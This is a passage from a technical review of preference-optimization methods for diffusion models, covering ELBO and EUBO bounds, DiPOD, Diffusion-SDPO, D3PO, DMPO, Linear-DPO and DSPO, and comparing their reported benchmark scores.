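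That direction is plausible. The power $k$ gives more weight to the masked texts from which the model recovers a word with high probability, and these contribute most to the probability of the answer. In the two-route example, which uses the general bound, the EUBO gradient with $k = 2$ gives the routes weights of 0.94 and 0.06 instead of the correct 0.8 and 0.2. The ELBO gradient errs in the opposite direction, and an equal mixture of the two has weights of 0.72 and 0.28, which are closer to the correct values than either gradient's weights.

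For bad answers, Wang and colleagues use an equal mixture of the two bounds. They do so because the mixture can have a less noisy gradient than either bound, and because the EUBO is hard to estimate, since the logarithm of an average over a few samples is biased downward. They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the model behind LLaDA 1.5, on GSM8K, the harder mathematics problems in MATH500, the number puzzle Countdown and small Sudokus. The runs in the table below differ only in how they treat bad answers. Scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three output lengths.

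| Bad answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| ELBO lowered | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| EUBO lowered | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Mixture lowered | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

The mixture does best on every task, but lowering the ELBO achieves most of the improvement over ignoring bad answers, even though it has no theoretical guarantee. On Countdown, lowering the ELBO adds 21.6 points, and the mixture adds another 2.8. The clearest sign of a problem is on Sudoku, where the ELBO version's reward rose quickly but stopped improving early.

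In the same experiments, the choice of masking pattern mattered more on Countdown. LLaDA generates its answers in blocks from left to right, so most of the patterns that random masking produces never occur during generation. Masking in blocks during training too raised the EUBO version's score from 45.4 to 69.3. This change addresses the mismatch between the forward process $q$ and the trajectory posterior by making $q$ more like the routes that generation takes.

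### Making the bound tight again

DiPOD still uses the ELBO but is designed to keep it tight. Jiang and colleagues describe the failure as a double drift, in which the ELBO first moves away from the log-probability and its gradient then moves away from the gradient that would improve the policy. They note that training can lower a bad answer's ELBO by damaging the diffusion model instead of making the answer less likely. In an earlier version of the paper, *Diffusion Policy Optimization without Drifting Apart*, they note that preference training for LLaDA 1.5 also substitutes the ELBO for the log-probability, so the diagnosis applies to DPO with ELBOs as well.

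Their remedy is self-distillation, which means training the model on its own output. Freeze a copy of the current policy, call its distribution $p_{\mathrm{old}}$, draw samples from it and maximize their average ELBO:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[\log p_{\mathrm{old}}\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,p_\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[G_\theta\big].$$

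The first term on the right is fixed and neither of the other two quantities can be negative, so the maximum is where both are zero. At that point the model produces the same distribution as before and has no gap. In the one-pixel model, self-distillation turns the reversed decoder back into the reference decoder, which produces the same images. (If the slope moves gradually, the images do change along the way, because the slope has to pass through zero.)

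This works only if the model can represent its current distribution with a tight bound, which DiPOD's theory assumes. The decoder with $a = 0$ violates this assumption, because its images have variance 0.5 and no setting of $a$ and $b$ gives that variance with a tight bound. Self-distillation would move $a$ to 0.47 and raise the variance to 0.72, undoing part of what training had achieved. Jiang and colleagues prove a guarantee for the case where the assumption holds, the objectives are smooth and the steps are small. If each round of self-distillation comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best ELBO, the next policy update improves the expected reward unless the gradient is already of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

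Full self-distillation before every update would take too long, so the practical version adds $\kappa\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta$ for every sampled answer, good or bad, with $\kappa = 0.05$ in the language experiments. If the samples come from the current policy, the average of $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ over them is zero, because probabilities always sum to one. The extra term is then, on average, $-\kappa$ times the gradient of the gap, and affects nothing else.

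In a small test, Jiang and colleagues trained a model that generates two tokens, each A or B, in random order. It has six parameters, so they could compute every probability, gap and gradient exactly. The bound was tight at the start. Over 1,500 steps, the gap grew substantially with FPO, a method that uses the ELBO for both good and bad samples. It grew less with SPG, but still substantially. Adding the self-distillation term kept the gap under control with both methods. Sampling noise can't explain the growth, since the gradients were exact.

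The language experiments used LLaDA-8B-Instruct again, with outputs of 256 tokens.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FPO | 81.5 | 36.6 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| FPO with DiPOD | 83.2 | 37.0 | 75.4 | 25.8 |
| SPG | 84.2 | 37.8 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
| SPG with DiPOD | 84.9 | 40.0 | 80.1 | 97.6 |

The gains on the two puzzles are large but fragile. At output lengths of 128 and 512, DiPOD made SPG worse on both Sudoku and Countdown, where the score fell from 68.8 to 44.5 at length 128 and from 70.3 to 55.5 at length 512. On Countdown at length 256, the score was 80.1 with $\kappa = 0.05$, but 55.5 with 0.03 and 52.7 with 0.07. Jiang and colleagues report that results differ widely between random seeds and that Sudoku runs tend to end near 25%, 40% or 100%, so a single run can easily be misleading.

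The SPG baseline is also weaker than the one Wang and colleagues published. They reported 86.1 on GSM8K, 40.0 on MATH500 and 70.7 on Countdown at the same length. Compared with those scores, DiPOD is ahead only on Countdown, by 9 points instead of 28. The Sudoku scores aren't comparable, because SPG's prompts included three worked examples. FPO's rise on Countdown from 12.5 to 75.4 is the strongest evidence that a loose bound can ruin training, and the two-token test is the strongest evidence for the mechanism.

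In the experiment closest to images, a continuous flow model controls a simulated humanoid robot that learns to imitate recorded movements. One round of self-distillation before training improved the reward and let the robot follow the movements for longer. This tests whether a tight bound helps at the start of training, but provides little evidence about drift later in training.

### What images would take

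An upper bound for images has to be built from the general formula, because the word-by-word version relies on masking, as Jiang and colleagues point out. For DPO, a guaranteed margin needs a bound in the right direction for each of the four log-probabilities:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x^w)-\mathrm{EUBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w)-\mathrm{EUBO}_\theta(x^l)+\mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l) \;\le\; m_\theta.$$

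A loss with this margin would be a true upper bound on the DPO loss. For the reversed decoder with $k = 2$, the guaranteed margin is −2, whereas the surrogate margin was +2. At $\beta = 1$, the loss is 2.13 instead of 0.13, so training would avoid this policy.

The EUBO is hard to estimate because its logarithm is outside the average over complete trajectories. It therefore doesn't split into one term per denoising step, and a single random noise level is no longer enough. A single complete trajectory isn't enough either, because $\frac1k\log W^k$ is just $\log W$, whose average is the ELBO, so the method would be lowering the ELBO again.

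Taking more samples reduces the error slowly. For the loser at 1 under the reversed decoder, the standard deviation of $W^2$ is about 3,000 times its mean, so it takes about nine million samples to bring the standard error down to the size of the mean. This model has only one pixel, one step and a gap of 2 nats. A usable bound for images would need either a much better way of proposing trajectories or a different inequality that splits into steps.

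DiPOD's term would carry over more easily, because it is an ordinary denoising loss on images the policy has just generated. Most of the extra computation would go into generating those images, which takes 20 to 50 network evaluations each, while Diffusion-DPO needs only four for a whole pair. Using the winners in the dataset would avoid generating new images, but they aren't samples from the policy, so the extra term would also pull the policy towards them. This would be supervised fine-tuning, which may be useful but has a different effect from training on the policy's own samples.

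### Denoising errors that rise on both images

If Diffusion-DPO damages the model to widen the margin, the damage should be visible in the denoising errors. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked these errors while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 for 2,000 steps with 2,048 pairs per step. It measured half the change in error relative to the reference model, $\tfrac12\Delta^w$ for winners and $\tfrac12\Delta^l$ for losers. The winner value minus the loser value became steadily more negative, as the loss is designed to achieve, but both errors rose, and the error on losers rose faster. Images generated during training developed oversaturated colors and texture artifacts.

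Fu and colleagues explain this with the geometry of the gradients. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors. A small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the winner's error and raises the loser's changes them by

$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l\big)\quad\text{and}\quad +\eta\,\big(\|g_l\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l\big).$$

Two images for the same prompt share much of their content, so their gradients often point in similar directions. If $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and the angle between them is 45 degrees, then $g_w\cdot g_l = 1.41$. The winner's error rises by $0.41\,\eta$ and the loser's by $2.59\,\eta$. If the lengths are swapped, both errors fall, because the winner's gradient is now the larger one.

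Their method, Diffusion-SDPO, multiplies the loser's gradient by

$$\lambda = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w\!\cdot g_l},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, and leaves it unchanged when the two gradients don't point in similar directions. With $\mu = 0$ the winner's error stays constant to first order, and larger values lower it. Computing $\lambda$ from the gradients of all the network's weights took 314 seconds per training step. Fu and colleagues use the gradients with respect to the network's output instead, which took 184 seconds, against 183 for plain Diffusion-DPO, and gave almost the same scores. With the safeguard, both denoising errors fell.

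The scores below come from three preference models and are for the prompts of the HPS v2 benchmark.

| Model | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.2088 | 0.2697 | −0.05 |
| Fine-tuned on winners only | 0.2168 | 0.2838 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 0.17 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.2174 | 0.2827 | 0.62 |
| SDXL | 0.2290 | 0.2900 | 0.90 |
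| Fine-tuned on winners only | 0.2228 | 0.2883 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2288 | 0.2927 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.2308 | 0.2938 | 1.03 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard gives about the same results as fine-tuning on the winners alone. This is unsurprising, because Fu and colleagues set $\mu = 0.9$ there, which cuts the loser's influence to a tenth of what would keep the winner's error constant. The SDXL results are better evidence for the method. Fine-tuning on the winners alone made that model worse on all three measures, so the losers must contribute something, and the safeguard with $\mu = 0.6$ improved slightly on plain Diffusion-DPO.

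### A loser that becomes more probable

The opposite symptom appears in D3PO, which trains on trajectories the model itself generated. *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks* (Wu, Huang et al., 2025) reports that the loser's log-ratio kept rising while D3PO trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, whether the pairs came from automatic scores for aesthetics, compressibility or ImageReward. The policy was becoming more likely to take the denoising steps that led to the rejected images, and the margin could grow only because the winner's log-ratio rose faster.

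Wu and colleagues worry that such a model will produce more violent or distorted images. The measurement supports this less than it seems to, because the log-ratio is expected to rise on the policy's own samples. Averaged over those samples, the log-ratio of a step is the KL divergence between the policy's step and the reference model's, which is positive whenever the two differ. The losers share in this increase to the extent that they are fresh samples from the policy.

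Suppose the reference model's step is $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, higher values are better, and training has moved the policy's step to $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$. If we draw two values from the policy and call the lower one the loser, the loser's average value is 1.44, which is better than 92% of what the reference model would produce. Its average log-ratio is +0.87, which means that improving has made the policy more likely to produce this loser.

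RDPO adds a penalty when the loser's log-ratio is positive. The printed formula subtracts a negative quantity inside the logistic function, which would reward the model for giving the loser a high probability, so the reported effect requires the opposite sign. Adding the penalty to D3PO raised the aesthetic score on animal prompts from 6.46 to 7.33 and ImageReward from 0.95 to 1.14, averaged over three runs.

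The penalty may work mainly by keeping the policy near the reference model. The evidence on generalization fits this. D3PO trained on animal prompts scored 5.20 for aesthetics on general prompts, slightly below the untrained model's 5.28, and it collapsed when Wu and colleagues tripled the number of training samples. RDPO scored 5.77 and kept improving. But RDPO also ranks individual denoising steps by how much they improve the expected score, so the difference can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

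### What DPO causes and what the ELBO adds

In Diffusion-DPO, the rising errors mean that the ELBOs fall, if we ignore the timestep weights, so both images appear to become less probable. In D3PO, by contrast, both become more probable, and the winner's probability rises more than the loser's. DPO allows either outcome because its loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios.

The training data probably explains much of the contrast. The average log-ratio can't be negative over the policy's own samples, as in D3PO, and can't be positive over the reference model's samples, where it is minus a KL divergence. Pick-a-Pic's images come from other models, so neither rule applies exactly. But the images stay fixed while the policy changes, and a changing policy tends to lose probability on images it isn't learning to produce.

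The tendency of winner and loser to move together is a property of DPO, since it doesn't depend on the ELBO. D3PO makes no ELBO substitution, so a loose bound can't be what makes its loser more probable. The gradient argument for Diffusion-SDPO doesn't need an ELBO either. If the two errors are replaced with exact negative log-probabilities, the same algebra shows that a DPO step can make the winner less probable. This problem also occurs in ordinary language models, whose likelihoods are exact. DPOP, one of the baselines in the Diffusion-SDPO paper, is a rule from that field for protecting the winner.

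Training on ELBOs can widen the margin in a way that training on exact likelihoods can't. Probabilities sum to one, so if DPO with exact likelihoods makes both images less probable, others must become more probable. ELBOs have no such constraint, so all of them can fall at once. The reversed decoder lowers the ELBO of every image except the one at exactly 0, which stays the same. If training continues to $a = -1.414$, the winner's ELBO falls by 0.75 nats and the loser's by 4.5. The margin grows while the errors on both images rise, which is the pattern Fu and colleagues measured. But the true log-ratios are −0.46 for the winner and −0.16 for the loser, so the policy now ranks the loser above the winner.

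A less probable image and a wider gap both raise the denoising error, so the error curves can't show how much of the rise in Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes from each. Self-distillation, in which the model is trained further on its own images after Diffusion-DPO, could help tell them apart. A large fall in its denoising error on those images, without a lasting change in the images themselves, would mean that preference training had opened a gap.

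## What the finished loss optimizes

Diffusion-DPO's final loss is built from denoising errors, and training can lower it without improving the images. Several later papers examine what such a loss optimizes, regardless of what its derivation was meant to achieve. In their survey, Liu and colleagues mention two reinterpretations, as optimization of a distribution and as score matching weighted by preferences. A third treats the loss as ordinary fine-tuning, except that the loss on the rejected images is subtracted. Each reinterpretation comes with a criticism of Diffusion-DPO and a proposed replacement.

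### A forward KL divergence

The distribution view comes from the paper in which Li and colleagues introduced divergence minimization preference optimization (DMPO). They first extend DPO from two outputs to $K$ outputs for the same prompt. Each output is a whole trajectory with reward $r_i$ and log-ratio $\ell_i$, and the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}\,\log\frac{e^{\beta\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\ell_j}}.$$

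The first fraction is the probability that people like output $i$ best, and the second is the policy's prediction of that probability. With $K=2$ this is the DPO loss, averaged over the labels that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If all the trajectories come from the reference model and $K$ grows without limit, both sums become averages over that model. Li and colleagues prove that the gradient is then

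$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p^*\,\|\,\hat p_\theta),\qquad \hat p^*\propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r},\qquad \hat p_\theta\propto p_\theta^{\,\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\beta}.$$

The distribution $\hat p_\theta$ blends the policy with the reference model. It equals $\hat p^*$ exactly when the policy is proportional to $p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, which is the usual optimum. In the two-image example with $\beta=0.5$, the best policy produces A with probability 0.881, while $\hat p^*$ and $\hat p_\theta$ both give A a probability of 0.731.

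The proof correctly describes DPO on trajectories, where each trajectory has its own log-ratio. Diffusion-DPO instead averages the log-ratio over an image's noisy versions and then compares the averages. In the one-pixel model, suppose the reward is $-2x_0^2$ and $\beta=1$. The decoder with the reversed slope has a surrogate log-ratio of $-2x_0^2$, so its surrogate margin equals the reward gap for every pair, and no policy has a lower surrogate loss. But its images still follow $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, while the optimal policy's images follow $\mathcal{N}(0,\,0.2)$. The forward KL divergence from the optimal trajectory distribution to this policy's is 0.80 nats. Training on the theorem's loss would therefore still correct this policy.

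Li and colleagues extend their result to the practical loss by describing the per-step version as an upper bound. This accounts for the Jensen step, but not for replacing the trajectory posterior with $q$.

The condition on the data also matters, because Pick-a-Pic's images come from models such as SDXL-beta and Dreamlike, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, rather than from the reference model. With exact likelihoods and enough variety, this doesn't change the optimum among images the dataset covers, although it changes which errors count most during training. But the loss doesn't determine how often the policy should produce images the dataset doesn't cover. Suppose the reference model produces three kinds of image, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the dataset contains only A and B. The labels determine the ratio of A to B, but the policy could produce C 10%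 of the time or 99% of the time at the same loss. Labeled samples from the reference model would include C and so determine its probability too.

### Reversing the divergence

The DMPO paper criticizes the forward KL divergence for being mean-seeking. This divergence averages $\log(\hat p^*/\hat p_\theta)$ over the target distribution, so it heavily penalizes a policy that rarely produces something people like. A policy of limited flexibility therefore spreads out to cover the whole target distribution. The reverse divergence averages over the policy's own distribution and penalizes the policy for producing what the target rarely contains.

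For example, suppose the target distribution for one pixel has two narrow peaks, one at 1 with 60% of the probability and one at −1 with 40%, each with standard deviation 0.1. If the model can only produce a single Gaussian, the forward divergence is lowest at mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.98. About 71% of that Gaussian's samples are more than 0.3 from both peaks. The reverse divergence is lowest when the Gaussian covers only the peak at 1.

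Forward and reverse KL have different optima here only if the model can't represent the target distribution. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the model's limited expressivity. But diffusion models are good at representing distributions with several peaks, and it isn't obvious that fine-tuned image models fail in this way.

Li and colleagues' demonstration uses points in the plane. A small network learns a broad Gaussian, and preference training then favors a mixture of two Gaussians, weighted 60% and 40%, over a third Gaussian in an undesirable region. Diffusion-DPO's samples leave the undesirable region but spread rather evenly, while DMPO's gather on the larger of the two preferred peaks. Li and colleagues count this in DMPO's favor, but if the aim is the optimal policy, losing the smaller peak is also an error. The paper also lists greater diversity among DMPO's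 benefits, although mode-seeking should reduce diversity, and its five automatic metrics can't measure diversity because they all score images one at a time.

The argument has little to do with diffusion. The proof doesn't use the noise schedule, the ELBO or the forward process, and it works equally well with texts in place of trajectories. Li and colleagues name two earlier methods, EXO and f-PO, that applied the same idea to language models, where likelihoods are exact. So if the objection is right, it applies to DPO in general, and computing an image's probability exactly would not fix the problem.

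For a pair with scaled margin $u$, let $s=\sigma(u)$ be the policy's predicted probability that the winner wins. The DMPO loss is

$$f(u) = s\log s+(1-s)\log(1-s)-s\log(1-\alpha)-(1-s)\log\alpha.$$

The smoothing coefficient $\alpha$ acts as an assumed chance that the label is wrong. Li and colleagues set it to 0.01 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and to 0.1 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The gradient has a simple form:

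$$f'(u)=\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)\,(u-u^*),\qquad u^*=\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=0.01$ the target margin $u^*$ is 4.6. A pair that the policy ranks badly wrong, at $u=-5$, gets a weight of 0.06, compared with 0.99 under the logistic loss. In training on pairs, mode-seeking means giving such pairs little weight. This also makes the loss less sensitive to mislabeled pairs, which could help with noisy human labels even if the KL argument is wrong.

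The optimum is no longer shared when each pair has a single label. If a share $p$ of people prefer A to B, the average DMPO loss is lowest at a margin of $(2p-1)\,u^*$, while the Bradley-Terry reward gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For $p=0.731$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the DMPO margin is 2.12 and the reward gap is 1. DMPO recovers the reward only if the loss uses the true preference probability for each pair, which can't be determined from a single label.

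DMPO also keeps the approximations it inherits from Diffusion-DPO, and the Jensen step becomes less secure because the function $f$ is convex only on an interval, which at $\alpha=0.01$ runs from about −0.41 to 5.60. Li and colleagues argue that training moves $u$ from 0 up to $u^*$, which is inside the interval. But Jensen's inequality requires convexity across all the values that $u$ takes over noise levels and noise draws, and many of those will be negative. With margins of −5 and −1 at two noise levels, the average of the losses, which should be the upper bound, is 3.66, while the loss at the average margin is 4.20.

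According to a second theorem, DMPO's gradient points in the same direction as that of the original reinforcement learning objective, assuming many samples from the reference model and $\beta=1$. Training instead sets $\beta$ to 2,000, 6,000 and 100 for the three models. At step 500 of Stable Diffusion 1.5's schedule, the earlier conversion to nats turns 2,000 into a value far from 1, about 0.04 if the code averages the errors over the image or about 600 if it sums them, as the printed pseudocode does.

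In the reported results, DMPO beat Diffusion-DPO on PickScore for 73.4% of the Pick-a-Pic test prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but for only 51.5% with SDXL. On HPS, it beat Diffusion-DPO for 67% of the prompts with SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the average PickScore was 0.2223 before training, 0.2281 with Diffusion-DPO and 0.2294 with DMPO.

### Fine-tuning with a minus sign

Li and colleagues, in *Linear-DPO*, begin with the gradient of the finished loss. Write $\bar\beta$ for the whole multiplier $\beta T\lambda(t)$, so that $u=-\bar\beta\,(\Delta^w-\Delta^l)$. Then

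$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\bar\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta\big(\|\epsilon^w-\epsilon_\theta(x^w_t,t,c)\|^2-\|\epsilon^l-\epsilon_\theta(x^l_t,t,c)\|^2\big)\Big].$$

The first squared error is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the winner, and the second is the same loss on the loser with its sign reversed. The logistic factor scales both.

They object mainly to this factor. They argue that the gradient can fade in a language model once the preferred answer is clearly ahead, but that an image generator learns by regression and needs many small updates to improve fine detail. An early fade therefore stops its training too soon, which they call pseudo-convergence. They also object that $\bar\beta$ is hard to tune because it sets both how sharply the loss separates pairs and how large the updates are.

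Linear-DPO removes the leading factor $\bar\beta$ and uses the clipped line $0.5-0.2u$ as the weight. This line drops below the logistic weight $\sigma(-u)$ at a margin $u$ of about 1.8 and reaches its floor of 0.01 at 2.45, where the logistic weight is still 0.08. The logistic weight falls below that floor only beyond a margin of 4.6.

The updates more likely keep going because the multiplier is smaller. Li and colleagues cite 2,500 for existing methods, but after a search they use 250 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the policy leads on a pair by 0.001 in denoising error, the margin is 2.5 with the larger multiplier and 0.25 with the smaller one. The logistic weight is 0.076 with the larger multiplier and 0.438 with the smaller one, where the linear weight is 0.45. Lowering $\bar\beta$ in the original loss and adjusting the learning rate would have nearly the same effect.

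The fade is also useful when people disagree about a pair. Updates from the two labels then balance at some margin, and the logistic weight makes that margin equal to the reward gap. With linear weights, the balancing margin is $2.5\,(2p-1)$ instead. The table gives the balancing margin for each loss, assuming the policy can set the margin freely.

| Share preferring A | Reward gap, and Diffusion-DPO | Linear-DPO | DMPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | DMPO, $\alpha=0.01$ |
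| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 73.1% | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 2.12 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.00 | 1.76 | 3.68 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.45 | 2.15 | 4.50 |

For pairs on which people disagree, the linear weight is a reasonable stand-in for the logistic one. The larger departure from preference optimization is Linear-DPO's reference model, which is a moving average of the policy rather than a frozen copy. It keeps 99.5% of its old weights at each update, so it trails the policy by about 200 updates. If the policy stopped changing, the reference would catch up and every margin would return to zero. The two labels get equal weight at a margin of zero, so a pair that 73.1% of people judge the same way would start to change the policy again. The policy therefore can't settle while it could still satisfy some preference better, and nothing keeps it close to the original model.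 In practice, Li and colleagues stop training at some point and evaluate the best checkpoint.

The fine-tuning view explains why plain fine-tuning on the winners beat Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is otherwise hard to explain. On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, the untrained model had a PickScore of 0.2075. Plain fine-tuning raised it to 0.2137, Diffusion-DPO to 0.2119 and Linear-DPO to 0.2177. Adding the loser's half of the gradient seems to have removed part of the gain that Diffusion-DPO would have made from the winners alone. On SDXL, plain fine-tuning lowered the score from 0.2229 to 0.2171, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 0.2271 and Linear-DPO to 0.2283.

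The source of the images explains this. Suppose quality is a single number, the policy's images follow a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean $m$, and training can change only $m$. The gradient of the log-probability of an image at $x$ with respect to $m$ is $x-m$. With a winner at 3 and a loser at 2, a weak policy with $m=0$ gets a gradient of +3 from the winner alone and +1 from the winner minus the loser. A strong policy with $m=5$ gets −2 from the winner alone, which lowers its quality, but still gets +1 from the difference. Many Pick-a-Pic images are better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces, so imitating the winners improves it. SDXL gains little from imitating them and can learn only from the difference between winners and losers.

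If the pairs came from the reference model, this conflict would not exist at the start of training. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples, so the average gradients for winners and losers would be opposites. Fine-tuning on the winners would then initially move the model in the same direction as DPO.

The cancellation is less complete in real networks than in the Gaussian. Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a flow-matching model, on datasets of increasing quality and scored it with HPSv3, a newer preference model. It scored 12.18 before training. Training on Pick-a-Pic lowered the score with every method, to 11.35 with plain fine-tuning, 11.59 with Diffusion-DPO and 11.84 with Linear-DPO, so contrast only partly protects a strong model from poor data. After training on 210,008 pairs of real photographs and images from recent models,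 the score was 11.99 with plain fine-tuning, 13.27 with Diffusion-DPO and 13.62 with Linear-DPO.

### Matching the score of preferred images

Dividing a network's noise estimate by $-\sigma_t$ gives an estimate of the score, which is the gradient of the noisy images' log-density. Pretraining is therefore score matching, and *DSPO* (Zhu, Xiao and Honavar, 2025) argues that preference training should also be score matching. It objects that Diffusion-DPO takes its loss from language models and can only estimate it, which may limit how well the method works.

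They say the problem is that the original DPO loss is an upper bound on the finished loss. The Jensen step gives the opposite inequality, and after $q$ is substituted, neither inequality holds for the DPO loss on images. Their concern about the estimate is still reasonable, but it doesn't depend on that inequality.

Direct score preference optimization (DSPO) gives the network a new target, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the score of the data plus the score of a preference model. Bayes' rule shows where the sum comes from. The density of noisy images, given that they win, is proportional to their ordinary density times their probability of winning, so

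$$\nabla\log p(x_t\mid c,\text{win})=\nabla\log p(x_t\mid c)+\nabla\log P(\text{win}\mid x_t,c).$$

For the probability of winning, Zhu and colleagues use a Bradley-Terry model at each noise level, with DPO's implicit reward for one denoising step:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\big(r(x^w_t)-r(x^l_t)\big),\qquad r(x_t)=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{t+1},c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{t+1},c)}.$$

Both steps are Gaussian with the same variance, so the gradient of the log-ratio is the difference of their means divided by that variance. For small steps with variance $g^2(t)$, this is $-(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}})/\sigma_t$. Write $w=\sigma\big(r(x^l_t)-r(x^w_t)\big)$ for the weight that comes from differentiating $\log\sigma$. Multiplying everything by $-\sigma_t$ turns the target score into a target for the noise prediction:

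$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon^w+\beta\,w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x^w_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_t,t,c)\big].$$

At the start of training the bracket is zero, so the loss reduces to plain fine-tuning on the winner. Later, the target lies somewhat further in the direction the network has already moved. The loser affects the loss only through the scalar $w$. This would explain why DSPO scores so close to plain fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 0.2138 against 0.2137 in the Linear-DPO paper and 0.2120 against 0.2124 in the DMPO paper.

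The target also relies on approximations. It assumes that the label for the finished images holds at every noise level, and its one-step reward omits the same normalizing constant as D3PO. The reward also comes from the policy being trained, so it is correct only once the policy is. Because the implicit reward starts at zero, the policy would never leave its starting point if the data were unselected samples from the reference model, so its initial movement comes from the selection of winners.

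Suppose the reference model generates a single pixel from a standard Gaussian, the pairs come from that model, and the reward is $kx_0$ with $k$ small. The DPO optimum shifts the mean by $k/\beta$. Fine-tuning on the winners shifts it by $k/2$, and a network that matches the target above shifts it by $k/(2-\beta)$. These last two shifts are nearly equal when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.1$, the target gives a shift of $0.53k$, while DPO gives $10k$. Zhu and colleagues prove that DSPO has the same optimization direction as reinforcement learning under certain conditions, but in this example the target agrees with DPO only at $\beta=1$.

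The target also moves when the data comes from other models. If the dataset's images have mean $m$ and the reference model's have mean 0, the shift becomes $(2m+k)/(2-\beta)$. At $\beta=1$, the policy's mean moves by $2m+k$, which is twice the distance to the dataset's mean plus the preference $k$. The $2m$ term helps if the dataset is better than the model, but it doesn't depend on which image people preferred in each pair. With exact likelihoods, DPO would still shift the mean by $k/\beta$.

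One can also target the optimal policy's score directly. It equals the reference model's score plus the gradient of the log of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the clean images that a noisy one could become. *Direct Distributional Optimization for Provable Alignment of Diffusion Models* approximates this correction, known as Doob's $h$-transform, and bounds the final sampling error. It tests the method on synthetic and image data with the DPO objective. The advantage over DSPO is that the target doesn't assume that a noisy image has the same label as the finished one.

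The score view does identify something that Diffusion-DPO lacks, which is a value the network should predict. Suppose a certain noisy image could equally well have come from a winner or a loser, and the average noise in it is 0.4 for winners and 0.6 for losers. In pretraining on winners, the best prediction would be 0.4. In Diffusion-DPO, the error on winners minus the error on losers for a prediction $e$ is

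$$(0.4-e)^2-(0.6-e)^2=0.4e-0.2,$$

apart from a constant. This is a straight line, so lowering $e$ reduces it without limit. Only the changing logistic weight can stop the prediction from running off to values that are no distribution's score. The fade that Linear-DPO treats as a defect is the one part of the loss that does this job, and a floor of 0.01 on the weight removes it for pairs whose label never varies.

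### What the benchmark comparisons can show

All three replacements report better scores than Diffusion-DPO. The table gives average PickScores on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts from two of the papers.

| Method | SD 1.5, DMPO paper | SD 1.5, Linear-DPO paper | SDXL, DMPO paper | SDXL, Linear-DPO paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.2066 | 0.2075 | 0.2203 | 0.2229 |
| Fine-tuned on winners | 0.2124 | 0.2137 | 0.2224 | 0.2171 |
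| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2106 | 0.2119 | 0.2256 | 0.2271 |
| DSPO | 0.2120 | 0.2138 | 0.2256 | – |
| DMPO | 0.2165 | 0.2165 | 0.2264 | – |
| Linear-DPO | – | 0.2177 | – | 0.2283 |

Li and colleagues had no DMPO code or weights to run, so they copied its score of 0.2165 from the DMPO paper. The untrained model scores 0.0009 higher in their setup than in the DMPO paper's. Relative to the untrained model in each paper, DMPO gained 0.0099 and Linear-DPO gained 0.0102, which is practically a tie. On the PartiPrompts test set, DMPO gained more, 0.0066 against 0.0058.

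The papers also report conflicting baseline results. Fine-tuning SDXL on the winners improves it in one paper but damages it in the other and in the Diffusion-SDPO experiments. For DSPO on SDXL, the DMPO paper reports a PickScore win rate of 56.3% against the original model, while *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* reports 70%. The DMPO paper gives DSPO and Diffusion-DPO the same average of 0.2256 but win rates of 56.3% and 74.5%, so one of those entries may be a mistake.

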